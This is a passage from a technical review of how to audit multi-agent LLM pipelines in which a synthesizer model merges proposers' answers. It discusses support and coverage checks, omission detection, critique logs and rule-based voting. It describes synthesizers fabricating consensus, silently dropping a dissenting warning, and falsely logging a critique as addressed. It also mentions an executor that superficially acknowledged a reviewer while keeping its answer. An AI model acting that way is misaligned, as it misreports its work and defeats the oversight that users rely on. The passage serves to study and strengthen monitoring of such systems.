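This comparison changes two things at once, because Gemini 3.1 Pro is both a different model and a more capable one. *Verification Mirage* (2026) isolates the effect of a model checking its own work. Six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each writer's errors were, the study found that each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when it had written the answer itself. At those ratios, a model that accepts 30% of comparable errors by others would accept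 about 50% to 79% of its own.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checkers were similarly biased toward wrong solutions from their own model family, and accepted wrong answers more often the more they resembled the writer. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking themselves and the most from a checker from another family. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro belong to the same family, so a checker from another company might catch more errors than the gate did.

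### What 33 readers thought

In a blind comparison, 33 people read the raw debates and then two final texts, one from the ungated system and one from the gate. Two thirds found the ungated text more "fluent and diplomatic". In a deadlocked scenario where the gate had issued a divergence report, 75.8% judged the report more faithful to the evidence. Its average trust rating was 3.27 out of 5, compared with 2.45 for the ungated text (p = 0.004). In a scenario about allocating energy, readers trusted the two texts about equally.

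The score of 3.27 is only slightly above the middle of the scale. The participants were mostly students and graduates in technical fields. They had read the debates, so they could tell that the ungated text's consensus was false. The firm's manager would see only the final answer, and might well trust the more fluent version. Masłowski and Chudziak didn't test readers in that position, or measure whether the report led to better decisions.

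### How accurately models recognize support

A gate like this can be no more reliable than its sentence checks. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested several checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of 29,320 claims labelled by people as supported or unsupported by a source text. Scores are in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Guessing would score 50%. In mid-November 2026, the best published system averaged 79.45%.

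Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which they sell, scored 79.51%, effectively a tie. It combines three models and counts evidence against a claim only when two of them agree. The table compares it with each of those models on a sample of 2,992 claims:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 89.5% | 67.8% |
| Model B | 89.0% | 66.6% |
| Model C | 79.7% | 79.5% |
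| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% |

Models A and B each missed about a third of the unsupported claims. Model C caught more but rejected a fifth of the supported ones. Combining the three gave no significant gain in balanced accuracy over model C alone. However, on the full benchmark, models A and B both labeled a claim as supported with high confidence in about a fifth of cases, and they were right in 98.7% of those. A developer could accept those claims and send only the rest to a more expensive checker.

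Small errors in an otherwise correct text are the hardest to catch. In one part of the benchmark, which pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences, model A caught only 21 of 57 unsupported summaries, and the combined system caught 33. Many of the errors that only the combined system caught were wrong times or quantities, or two sides swapped. Reading the summaries one sentence at a time helped it find several of these. In the firm's answer, giving the wrong notice period or crediting A with C's advice would be a similar error.

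Wrong rejections also add up over a whole text. Suppose a checker accepts 89% of supported sentences and its errors are independent. A ten-sentence text in which every sentence is supported can pass a 0.95 gate only if the checker rejects none of them, so its chance of passing on the first try is $0.89^{10}$, or 31%. A fully supported twenty-sentence text can have one rejected sentence and has a 34% chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro may be more accurate than this on debate records, but some of the texts its gate blocked were probably better than their scores.

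The output of newer models still needs this kind of check. Hobbs and Hinson cite Vectara's October 2026 test of summaries, in which hallucination rates ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% among the latest models from four leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The older GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%.

### Why an audit needs both support and coverage

A badly incomplete answer can pass even a perfect support check. The coverage rate measures the share of input points that the text deals with.

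Suppose a synthesizer receives four critiques and writes ten sentences. The inputs support all ten, so the support rate is 1.0, but the text addresses only one critique, so the coverage rate is 0.25. The Active Provenance Gate would publish this text. Another ten-sentence text might address all four critiques but include four sentences about an agreement that never happened. Its coverage rate would be 1.0 and its support rate 0.6.

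Fabricated consensus can lower either measure. The sentence "All three reviewers recommend signing" is unsupported, so a support check should catch it. "A and B recommend signing after minor changes" is true, but if the text doesn't mention C, a reader will probably assume that nobody objected. Only a coverage check can catch that omission.

Fixing unsupported sentences can reduce a text's coverage. Suppose one sentence in a ten-sentence draft includes C's warning but wrongly has clause 14 transferring the firm's designs after the first payment instead of on signature. The checker rejects that sentence, so the support rate is 0.9. The synthesizer can pass the gate by correcting the detail or by deleting the sentence. Deleting it raises the rate to 9/9 but also removes the warning.

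In the 90 debates, the texts that passed after repair kept 97.3% of their original length but overlapped little in meaning with the first drafts. The synthesizer had therefore mostly rewritten its drafts instead of shortening them. Masłowski and Chudziak take this as a sign that the texts remained useful, but they didn't measure coverage, so correct points may have been lost.

An answer can score high on both measures without being good. A program could get 1.0 on both by pasting the three reviews together. Both measures compare the text only with its inputs, so they would miss an error that every proposer made. Someone still has to judge whether the recommendation is sound, because the audit can only check whether the synthesizer reported its inputs fairly.

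### Detecting what is missing

Omissions are harder to detect than unsupported claims. A checker can compare a claim in the text with the source, but to notice an omission it must first work out what the text should have included. In Chen, Chen and colleagues' *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewing answer keys detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

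Models can struggle to identify what was removed from a text even when they have the original to compare it with. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the items from poems, number sequences and code changes, then asked fourteen models to list what was missing. They scored the lists by F1, which penalizes both missed items and false reports. The best model averaged 71.2%, and no model scored above 40.0% on code changes. When the researchers inserted lines into poems instead, the three models they tested found nearly all of them. Markers at each gap, which a real checker would not have, raised scores by 35.7% on average, so much of the difficulty lay in noticing that anything was missing.

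These models are old, but more recent tests of whole answers also found weak results. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) asked model judges to separate complete from incomplete medical answers. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a judge ranks a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best judge on one dataset scored 0.56.

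The most useful remedy so far is to list the facts in the source and check whether the text contains each one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that ordinary judges do little better than chance at detecting omissions in clinical notes, and it tested two versions of this remedy. In the first, a pipeline extracts the facts without seeing the note, grades their importance, checks each one separately and flags the note if a critical fact is missing. In the second, a single prompt tells a reasoning model to list and check the facts itself.

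| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Notes with a critical omission flagged | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% |
| One prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% |

The best ordinary judge flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones. The listing methods are clearly better, but they still miss most omissions. The single prompt catches more omissions than the pipeline and costs about a tenth as much per note, but it returns only a score, while the pipeline names the missing fact. A manager who reads "the answer omits C's warning about clause 14" knows what to look for, whereas a manager given only a low score would have to reread all three reviews.

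The researchers had first tried averaging the pipeline's checks into a coverage score. Complete notes scored 0.953 on average and notes with an omission 0.929, because each note had about 38 facts and losing one hardly changed the score. In a smaller test set, a threshold on this score caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%. A developer should therefore keep the list of missing points as well as the coverage rate.

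This approach depends on a complete list, sensibly ranked by importance. Chen and colleagues found that models are much better at judging whether an item belongs in a set than at listing the whole set. In one test without reasoning, the largest model scored 0.77 for judging and 0.48 for listing. Extracting facts from a supplied document may be easier. In the clinical study, extraction recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down, excluding a few lists that failed a quality check.

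Ranking the facts was less reliable. Without written criteria, two leading models barely agreed on how serious it would be to omit a given fact (kappa 0.177). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.662, though that test used a different pair of models and more items. The firm could write a similar rubric, with loss of intellectual property near the top and invoice dates near the bottom.

A detector can also learn what matters from past documents. Lin and Welch (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained one on summaries clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. It predicts which sentences from a patient's record a clinician would include and flags those missing from the new summary. In a blinded review of 25 hospital admissions, clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary flagged by this detector, compared with 3.3 flagged by a pipeline of language models. An omission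 counted if either of two clinicians confirmed it. These numbers don't measure how many omissions both methods missed. A firm would also need a large archive of good contract reviews to train its own version.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* describes a counterfactual method that changes a fact in the source and measures whether the same summary becomes less likely, without needing to search the text. On 80 pairs of summaries that differed in one omitted fact, it had an AUC of 0.764 to 0.825, depending on the model, while the best method that only read the text scored 0.640. But rewording a fact without changing its meaning also affected the likelihoods, and correcting for this lowered the AUC to between 0.591 and 0.624. The method also requires someone to choose the fact in advance, so it could test for C's warning only if the developer already knew to look for it.

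People also miss errors. The clinical study cites an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors. Unlike the models, the doctors found omissions about as often as factual mistakes.

### Disagreement lost before the final draft

All these checks depend on the record still containing the disagreement. Some systems remove it earlier, when a shared memory holding two conflicting facts passes on only the higher-ranked one. The final text could then score 1.0 on both support and coverage against what the synthesizer received, even though one of the conflicting facts is missing.

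Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, measured how much this practice harms answers. Three agents debated questions about long conversations using facts from a shared memory, and a judge model gave the final answer. For 122 questions, they planted a false fact that contradicted the true one and gave it a later date, so that a memory that favored recent entries would select the false one. When the memory passed on only its top-ranked fact, answers scored 0.116 on F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer. When it passed on all the conflicting facts with their sources, the score rose to 0.456 and successful attacks fell from 22 to 7.

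The first version of the test showed a gain of only 0.084, because a limit on retrieval kept about three quarters of the planted contradictions from reaching the agents. Passing on disagreement helps only if the program retrieves both sides. Khan and colleagues got their most accurate answers by giving the agents the whole conversation, which took about 147,000 tokens per question. Three contract reviews are far shorter, so the firm's program can pass on and store all three in full.

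A program can also determine the overall view before a model writes it up. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tried this on film reviews. About 40% of the films had reviews that directly contradicted each other on at least one aspect, such as plot or pacing. A model first turned each review into a list of positive and negative opinions. A program then found the overall view that differed least from all the lists, and a model only put that view into words.

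When models combined the reviews while writing, GPT-5 and a few others handled disagreement reasonably well, but smaller or differently trained models did much worse. Separating combining from writing gave steadier results across models, but it doesn't guarantee that a minority view survives. If the program simply counts differing opinions, the closest description matches the majority on every aspect except where there is a tie. For the firm's contract, that rule would put A and B's recommendation to sign ahead of C's objection, though a developer could at least inspect the step where the program made that choice.

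## Designs that restrict and record the synthesizer's edits

Checking the finished text can't change how the synthesizer combined its inputs. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents need checks while they write, and a stored record of how they resolved each conflict, because a later check can't recover unsaved reasoning. Developers have tried several approaches, from asking the synthesizer for extra headings to replacing it with a fixed rule.

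### Required sections for disagreement

The lightest restriction is a fixed outline. In *Council Mode*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) sent each question to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A fourth model, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro, then had to write four sections: model consensus, model disagreement, unique findings and comprehensive analysis. It could list a point as consensus only if all of the first three models supported it. Its prompt also included instructions to give the reasoning behind each side of a disagreement and not to add claims that none of those models had made.

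On HaluEval, a benchmark for false or unsupported statements, 10.7% of the council's claims were wrong, compared with 16.7% for the best single model and 14.2% when a majority vote replaced the synthesizer. The majority vote removes both the synthesizer and its headings, so the comparison doesn't show whether the headings helped. A better test would give the same synthesizer the same replies with an ordinary instruction. Wu and colleagues also didn't test whether the synthesizer put the right points under each heading.

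Their definitions also leave out claims that two proposers make and the third doesn't mention. Consensus requires all three proposers to make the claim, a unique finding comes from exactly one, and the third proposer's silence isn't a disagreement. In the firm's contract review, C's warning about clause 14 would count as a unique finding because A and B never mention the clause. The synthesizer could list the warning in that section and still recommend signing in the comprehensive analysis, which has to answer the question.

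*Weighted Multi-Expert Synthesis for High-Stakes Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) describes Meta Council, a system whose synthesizer follows a longer outline. One model plays several experts, each of which must include points on which a reasonable colleague might disagree with it. The synthesizer then writes a summary, an analysis by theme, points of consensus, dissenting views, a table of risks, a recommendation and a confidence score. Each dissenting view includes the expert's name, weight and confidence.

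Liu tested the system on sets of twenty multiple-choice questions, with the small model Qwen 2.5 7B in every role. The table gives the number of right answers:

| Subject | Most confident expert | Vote | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Law | 15 | 11 | 10 |
| Software engineering | 16 | 15 | 10 |

In five repeats of the mixed test with different experts, synthesis averaged 79% and the vote 74%, so it isn't settled which of the two is better. In law and software engineering, synthesis did clearly worse than the most confident expert, though each field had only twenty questions. Liu suggests that these questions often have one answer fixed by a particular authority, such as a statute, and that the right answer is diluted by those of experts who miss it.

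These scores depend only on the final choice of answer, so they don't show whether the dissent section was accurate or useful. Liu tried to measure how often a dissenting view was right, but the result was near zero in every experiment. Liu attributes this to the difficulty of scoring free-text arguments against a lettered answer.

The confidence section looks even less informative. Average confidence was 0.50 for every subject and model that Liu lists, while accuracy on the multiple-choice tests ranged from 50% to 75%. The 0.50 is probably a default value rather than an estimate, which suggests that requiring a section doesn't ensure it will be informative.

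*pAI/MSc* (2026) describes a system for machine learning research whose synthesizer has a stricter instruction. It must address disagreements explicitly and give a reason for choosing one side. Readers can check that reason, but the synthesizer still decides which disagreements to mention.

### A saved analysis before the final draft

In a later version of *Council Mode*, Wu and colleagues split the synthesizer's work between two calls to Grok 4.6. An "analyst" call reads the three replies and writes a working document, in which it labels claims by proposer, sets out agreements and disagreements, and explains why it excluded unsupported claims. A "writer" call then receives only the question and this document, so it can't restore a point that the analyst dropped.

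Wu and colleagues compared this arrangement with ordinary one-step synthesis on the 100 DRACO tasks, without web access. They sorted the rubric's positive criteria by how many proposers had met them, then counted how many the final answer met:

| Proposers that met the criterion | Number of criteria | One-step synthesis | Analyst and writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,585 | 97.4% | 99.1% |
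| Two | 582 | 79.6% | 85.7% |
| One | 419 | 43.7% | 51.1% |

The analyst's instructions were to keep useful points that only one proposer made, but the final answers still missed about half of the criteria that only one proposer had met. Not all of these misses came from dropped content. In one case, the answer copied a list almost word for word from the analyst's document, but the judge gave it partial credit because of how the answer framed it.

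The two-step version scored 70.98 overall, compared with 69.12 for one-step synthesis and 70.52 for the best proposer, Claude Opus 5, alone. The two-step version wrote longer answers and used about three times as many output tokens for the synthesis. On the 68 tasks where the service reported the same version of Grok for both methods, one-step synthesis scored 1.69 points higher. It is therefore unclear whether the analyst improves the answers.

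The saved document is more clearly useful for reviewing what the final answer leaves out. For a question about insurance for investigative journalists, the analyst's exclusions included "Any ranking of Hiscox/Chubb as 'best' without a wording comparison". The final answer gave conditional advice instead of a firm ranking and lost rubric points for it. Because the document records this otherwise silent omission, a reviewer can find the decision, read the reason and disagree.

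But the documents average 7,150 words, while the final answers average 4,746. The writer also has instructions not to mention the proposers or the synthesis process, so a user who reads only the answer doesn't learn what the analyst excluded. The analyst compiles its own list of exclusions, so a point it overlooks won't be on the list.

### Returning the replies with the answer

A program can return the original replies along with the final answer instead of relying on the synthesizer's account of them. vLLM is widely used software for running language models, and its *Beyond One Model* describes this option in an open-source version of Fusion. The response can include every panel model's reply, the judge's analysis, the token count and a list of models that failed. If the program can't parse the judge's analysis, it keeps the raw text and marks the failure.

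The list of failed models matters because a developer can let the pipeline continue when a proposer crashes. If C's model failed, the synthesizer could truthfully report that every review it received recommended signing. The firm's manager would need the list to know that one review was missing.

Returning the replies requires no extra model calls, since the program already has them. Producing them is the expensive part. vLLM's *make Fusion adaptive and support repeated self-sampling* (2026), an August proposal in the project's issue tracker, describes a fixed number of calls, one per panel model plus two. Switching off the judge's analysis only hides it from the trace, and the developer still pays for the call. OpenRouter estimates that its own Fusion with three panel models costs four to five times as much as a single completion.

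In OpenRouter's response, the Fusion tool's output comes before the final message. OpenRouter tells developers in its guide to read the last message so that they don't mistake earlier commentary for the answer, but a program that displays only that message hides the panel from the user.

The manager could find C's warning, or discover that the reviewers never agreed, by comparing all three reviews with the final answer. But that would take most of the reading that the synthesizer was supposed to save. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds that existing systems often record sources and tool calls but do little to connect them to individual claims.

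*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a method that does not need stored replies. An auditor who holds a key for each agent uses statistical patterns in the final text to work out which agent wrote each part. The method suits a text that several agents wrote in turn. But a synthesizer writes every sentence itself, so the method would presumably attribute the whole answer to the synthesizer, including a warning that the synthesizer took from C.

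### Finding the stage that introduced an error

If a developer knows the right answers, a program can read the record. Barrak (2025) did this with a chain of three models in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the problem with the planner's answer in view, and a critic reviews the result and can replace it. The program saves the answer from each stage and compares it with the correct one.

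A *repair* occurs when a stage turns the previous stage's wrong answer into a right one. A *harm* occurs when it turns a right answer into a wrong one. For stage $k$ and $N$ questions, let $a_{k,i}$ be the stage's answer to question $i$ and $y_i$ the correct answer. Then

$$\text{repair rate} = \frac{\#\{i : a_{k-1,i} \neq y_i,\; a_{k,i} = y_i\}}{N}, \qquad \text{harm rate} = \frac{\#\{i : a_{k-1,i} = y_i,\; a_{k,i} \neq y_i\}}{N}.$$

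When the final answer is wrong, the program assigns the error to the earliest stage whose mistake no later stage repaired.

| Model | Role | Repair rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Executor | 1.27% | 0.25% |
| | Critic | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet | Executor | 10.01% | 0.25% |
| | Critic | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | Executor | 2.28% | 1.33% |
| | Critic | 5.20% | 0.89% |

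Barrak presents these rates as totals across three benchmarks, but the percentages match whole numbers of cases for only one of them, a set of 263 exam questions from AGIEval. If the rates come from that benchmark alone, Claude as executor repaired 79 of 789 answers and harmed 2.

The repair and harm rates don't establish Barrak's conclusion that Claude is an excellent executor and Gemini a weak corrector, because they count every question, including those where the previous answer was already right. Claude followed each of the three planners once, but Gemini never followed GPT-4o, whose plans on AGIEval were wrong 40% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini's and 13% for Claude's. Claude therefore had far more errors to fix. It would be fairer to divide repairs by the number of wrong inputs and harms by the number of right ones.

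A developer could count a synthesizer's rescues and losses in the same way, then test another model in its place.

Barrak's pipelines with structured handoffs were sometimes much more accurate than simple ones. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on programming questions rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. Keeping a record can't change an answer by itself, so the gain must come from the different roles and prompts. On logic questions, accuracy changed by less than three points in most configurations. The structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model, and Gemini alone came within about a point of the best pipeline on every benchmark.

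Barrak acknowledges that a system in use usually lacks the correct answers this method needs. Other researchers use models to search the logs of failed runs for the mistake that caused the failure. *CoLFA* (2026) says that methods that read the raw logs take little compute but have limited accuracy. In the tests in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), every method was much worse at finding the faulty step than at finding the faulty agent. A pipeline with three proposers and one synthesizer has few steps to search, so finding the faulty step should be easier.

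### A log entry for every critique

A developer can also require the synthesizer to account for each objection separately. For example, the synthesizer might write a draft that recommends signing the firm's contract, and the three proposers might return four critiques in total. The program numbers the critiques before passing them to the synthesizer, which must return a final text and a log. The log marks each critique as accepted, rejected with a reason, or unresolved, and for each one gives the number of the sentence that the synthesizer changed or left alone in response.

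| No. | Critique | Mark | Reason | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The notice period is ninety days, not thirty | Accepted | | 6 |
| 2 | Clause 14 gives the firm's designs to the supplier on signature | Accepted | | 11 |
| 3 | The delivery dates ignore public holidays | Rejected | Schedule B already allows for them | 8 |

The fourth critique, which warned that the liability cap might not cover a product recall, is missing. Ordinary code can find the gap by comparing two sets of numbers:

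```python
expected = {1, 2, 3, 4}
logged = {entry["number"] for entry in log}
missing = expected - logged    # {4}
```

The program sends the log back, and the synthesizer adds critique 4 as unresolved, with a new sentence telling the manager to ask about recalls. The code can also check that every mark is one of the three allowed, that every rejection has a reason, and that each sentence marked as changed differs from the draft. These checks don't require a model's judgment, but the program or the proposers must number the critiques, because a synthesizer that compiled its own list could leave one out before the check began.

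The log now passes every check, but the entry for critique 2 is false. Sentence 11, which used to be about invoices, now reads "The contract also raises some intellectual property considerations." The first sentence still recommends signing. The code can check that sentence 11 exists and has changed, but not whether the change addresses the critique, because that depends on what both texts mean. The Argonne executor exploited a similar weakness when it acknowledged the reviewer in its opening sentence but usually kept its answer.

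A model reviewer may stop raising an issue even though the revision didn't fix it. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), language models guided revisions of 22 papers, and model reviewers then assessed the new versions. Two people examined 174 issues that the reviewers no longer raised and that rewriting could have fixed, and found that the revisions had addressed only 81 (47%). A developer who sends the final text back to C's model and gets no further objection therefore shouldn't assume that the synthesizer dealt with clause 14.

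A second model could compare each critique with the response to it. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) includes a judge that does this for scientific disputes. The judge splits a critique into individual demands and labels each one answered, conceded, partial or dropped, with instructions to ignore which side is right. For critique 2, the second model should receive the recommendation as well as sentence 11, since the recommendation is what needed to change.

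The judge could also make mistakes, but with the log, it or a person has much less to read. To check critique 2, the manager reads one objection, one sentence and the recommendation instead of three reviews and the full answer. The example shows only what the checks can detect. Whether such a log would make a synthesizer more accurate is unknown.

### A fixed rule in place of a writer

The strictest design removes rewriting. *Verify, Then Vote*, which the software project Grainulation published in November 2026, describes a program that chooses among existing answers, as AgentAuditor does, but uses a fixed rule to make the final choice.

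In one design, five small models each search for sources, answer the question and cite up to three passages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then receives one answer and one cited passage at a time, and judges whether the passage supports the answer, contradicts it or does neither. A rule starts with the most common answer and switches to another only if Sonnet finds that a cited passage supports that other answer.

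On 1,000 questions, the rule raised accuracy to 85.0%, from 77.1% for a majority vote. On the 526 questions that some of the five models answered correctly and others did not, the rule corrected 91 of the vote's errors and introduced 12 new ones. Part of the gain came from ties, which the vote broke at random and the rule always broke the same way.

Before the safety test, Grainulation decided that the rule must not spoil more than 5% of the answers the vote got right. The rule spoiled 12 of 376, or 3.2%, but it failed the test because, allowing for chance, the true rate could have been as high as 5.5%.

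Grainulation then changed the rule to keep the most common answer whenever a source already supported it. With five different models on the same questions, the new rule corrected 73 errors and introduced 3. It passed the test, changing 0.75% of the vote's right answers to wrong ones, with an upper bound of 2.2%. Grainulation designed the change after seeing the first results and reused the questions, so the second test shows that the rule works with other models but doesn't show whether it works on new questions.

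The program saves the reason for every switch. Grainulation also used the proof checker Lean to prove that the rule can replace a right answer with a wrong one only if a source check backed the wrong one. A developer investigating an error therefore knows where to start. The proof doesn't guarantee that the source is true or that Sonnet read it correctly. A passage that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital still supports the answer "Sydney". Sonnet did depend on the passages, though. When Grainulation removed them or replaced them with unrelated text, 76 of the 91 corrections disappeared.

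The restriction lowers accuracy. When Sonnet received the same answers and passages and simply picked an answer, it was right on 93.9% of the 526 mixed questions, compared with 86.5% for the rule, a difference of about 39 questions. Sonnet also cost $0.014 per question, compared with $0.021 for the rule. Sonnet is much stronger than the five small models, so it may often have known the answer already.

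In return, the developer can rerun the decision without calling any model. For the 702 questions on which the five models had disagreed, Grainulation removed one model at a time and reapplied the rule to the saved answers and checks. The 3,510 reruns took 23 seconds in total, and the chosen answer changed in 9.4% of them. Rerunning the original decisions reproduced them exactly. With Sonnet as the judge, every rerun would need a new model call.

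A rule like this can't produce a contract review, but the firm could use it on a narrow question, such as who owns the designs after signature, if someone thought to ask it. C would cite clause 14, and the checker could confirm that the clause supports C's answer. The rule would then select C's answer over the majority's, unless the revised version included a passage that supported the majority.

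### What each design costs and who must read the record

| Design | Added cost | What it can catch | Who must read the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required sections | A longer answer | Disagreements that the synthesizer lists | The user |
| Saved analysis | One more call and about three times the output tokens for synthesis | Exclusions that the analyst lists | A reviewer with time for about 7,000 words |
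| Returned replies | Storage and display | Any omission or false report of agreement | A user or auditor who compares the texts |
| Stage-by-stage record | Little if the pipeline already has several stages | The stage that spoiled a right answer | A developer who knows the correct answers |
| Critique log | A short entry for each critique | Missing critiques, and false acceptances if someone compares the texts | Code for the numbers, a person or second model for the meaning |
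| Fixed rule | $0.021 per question for source checks, and lower accuracy than Sonnet's direct choice | The source check behind each switch | A developer investigating an error or testing a new rule |

The support and coverage rates and the Active Provenance Gate's checks can be computed only if someone has kept the replies, and most other checks depend on them too. Of these records, returned replies take the least effort to keep. They are also the easiest to ignore, because nothing in the final answer prompts the user to open them.

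A log that only the developer reads can improve the next version of the pipeline, but it comes too late to help the firm. In an experiment that Liu cites, strong agreement within a panel of AI advisers encouraged people to rely on it too much, and a single dissenting adviser helped them judge better when to rely on it. The firm's program could apply this finding by copying every rejected or unresolved critique verbatim beside the answer, bypassing the synthesizer. That list would still omit the falsely accepted warning about clause 14, so the program should also display any critique that a proposer had marked as serious, whatever the synthesizer decided.
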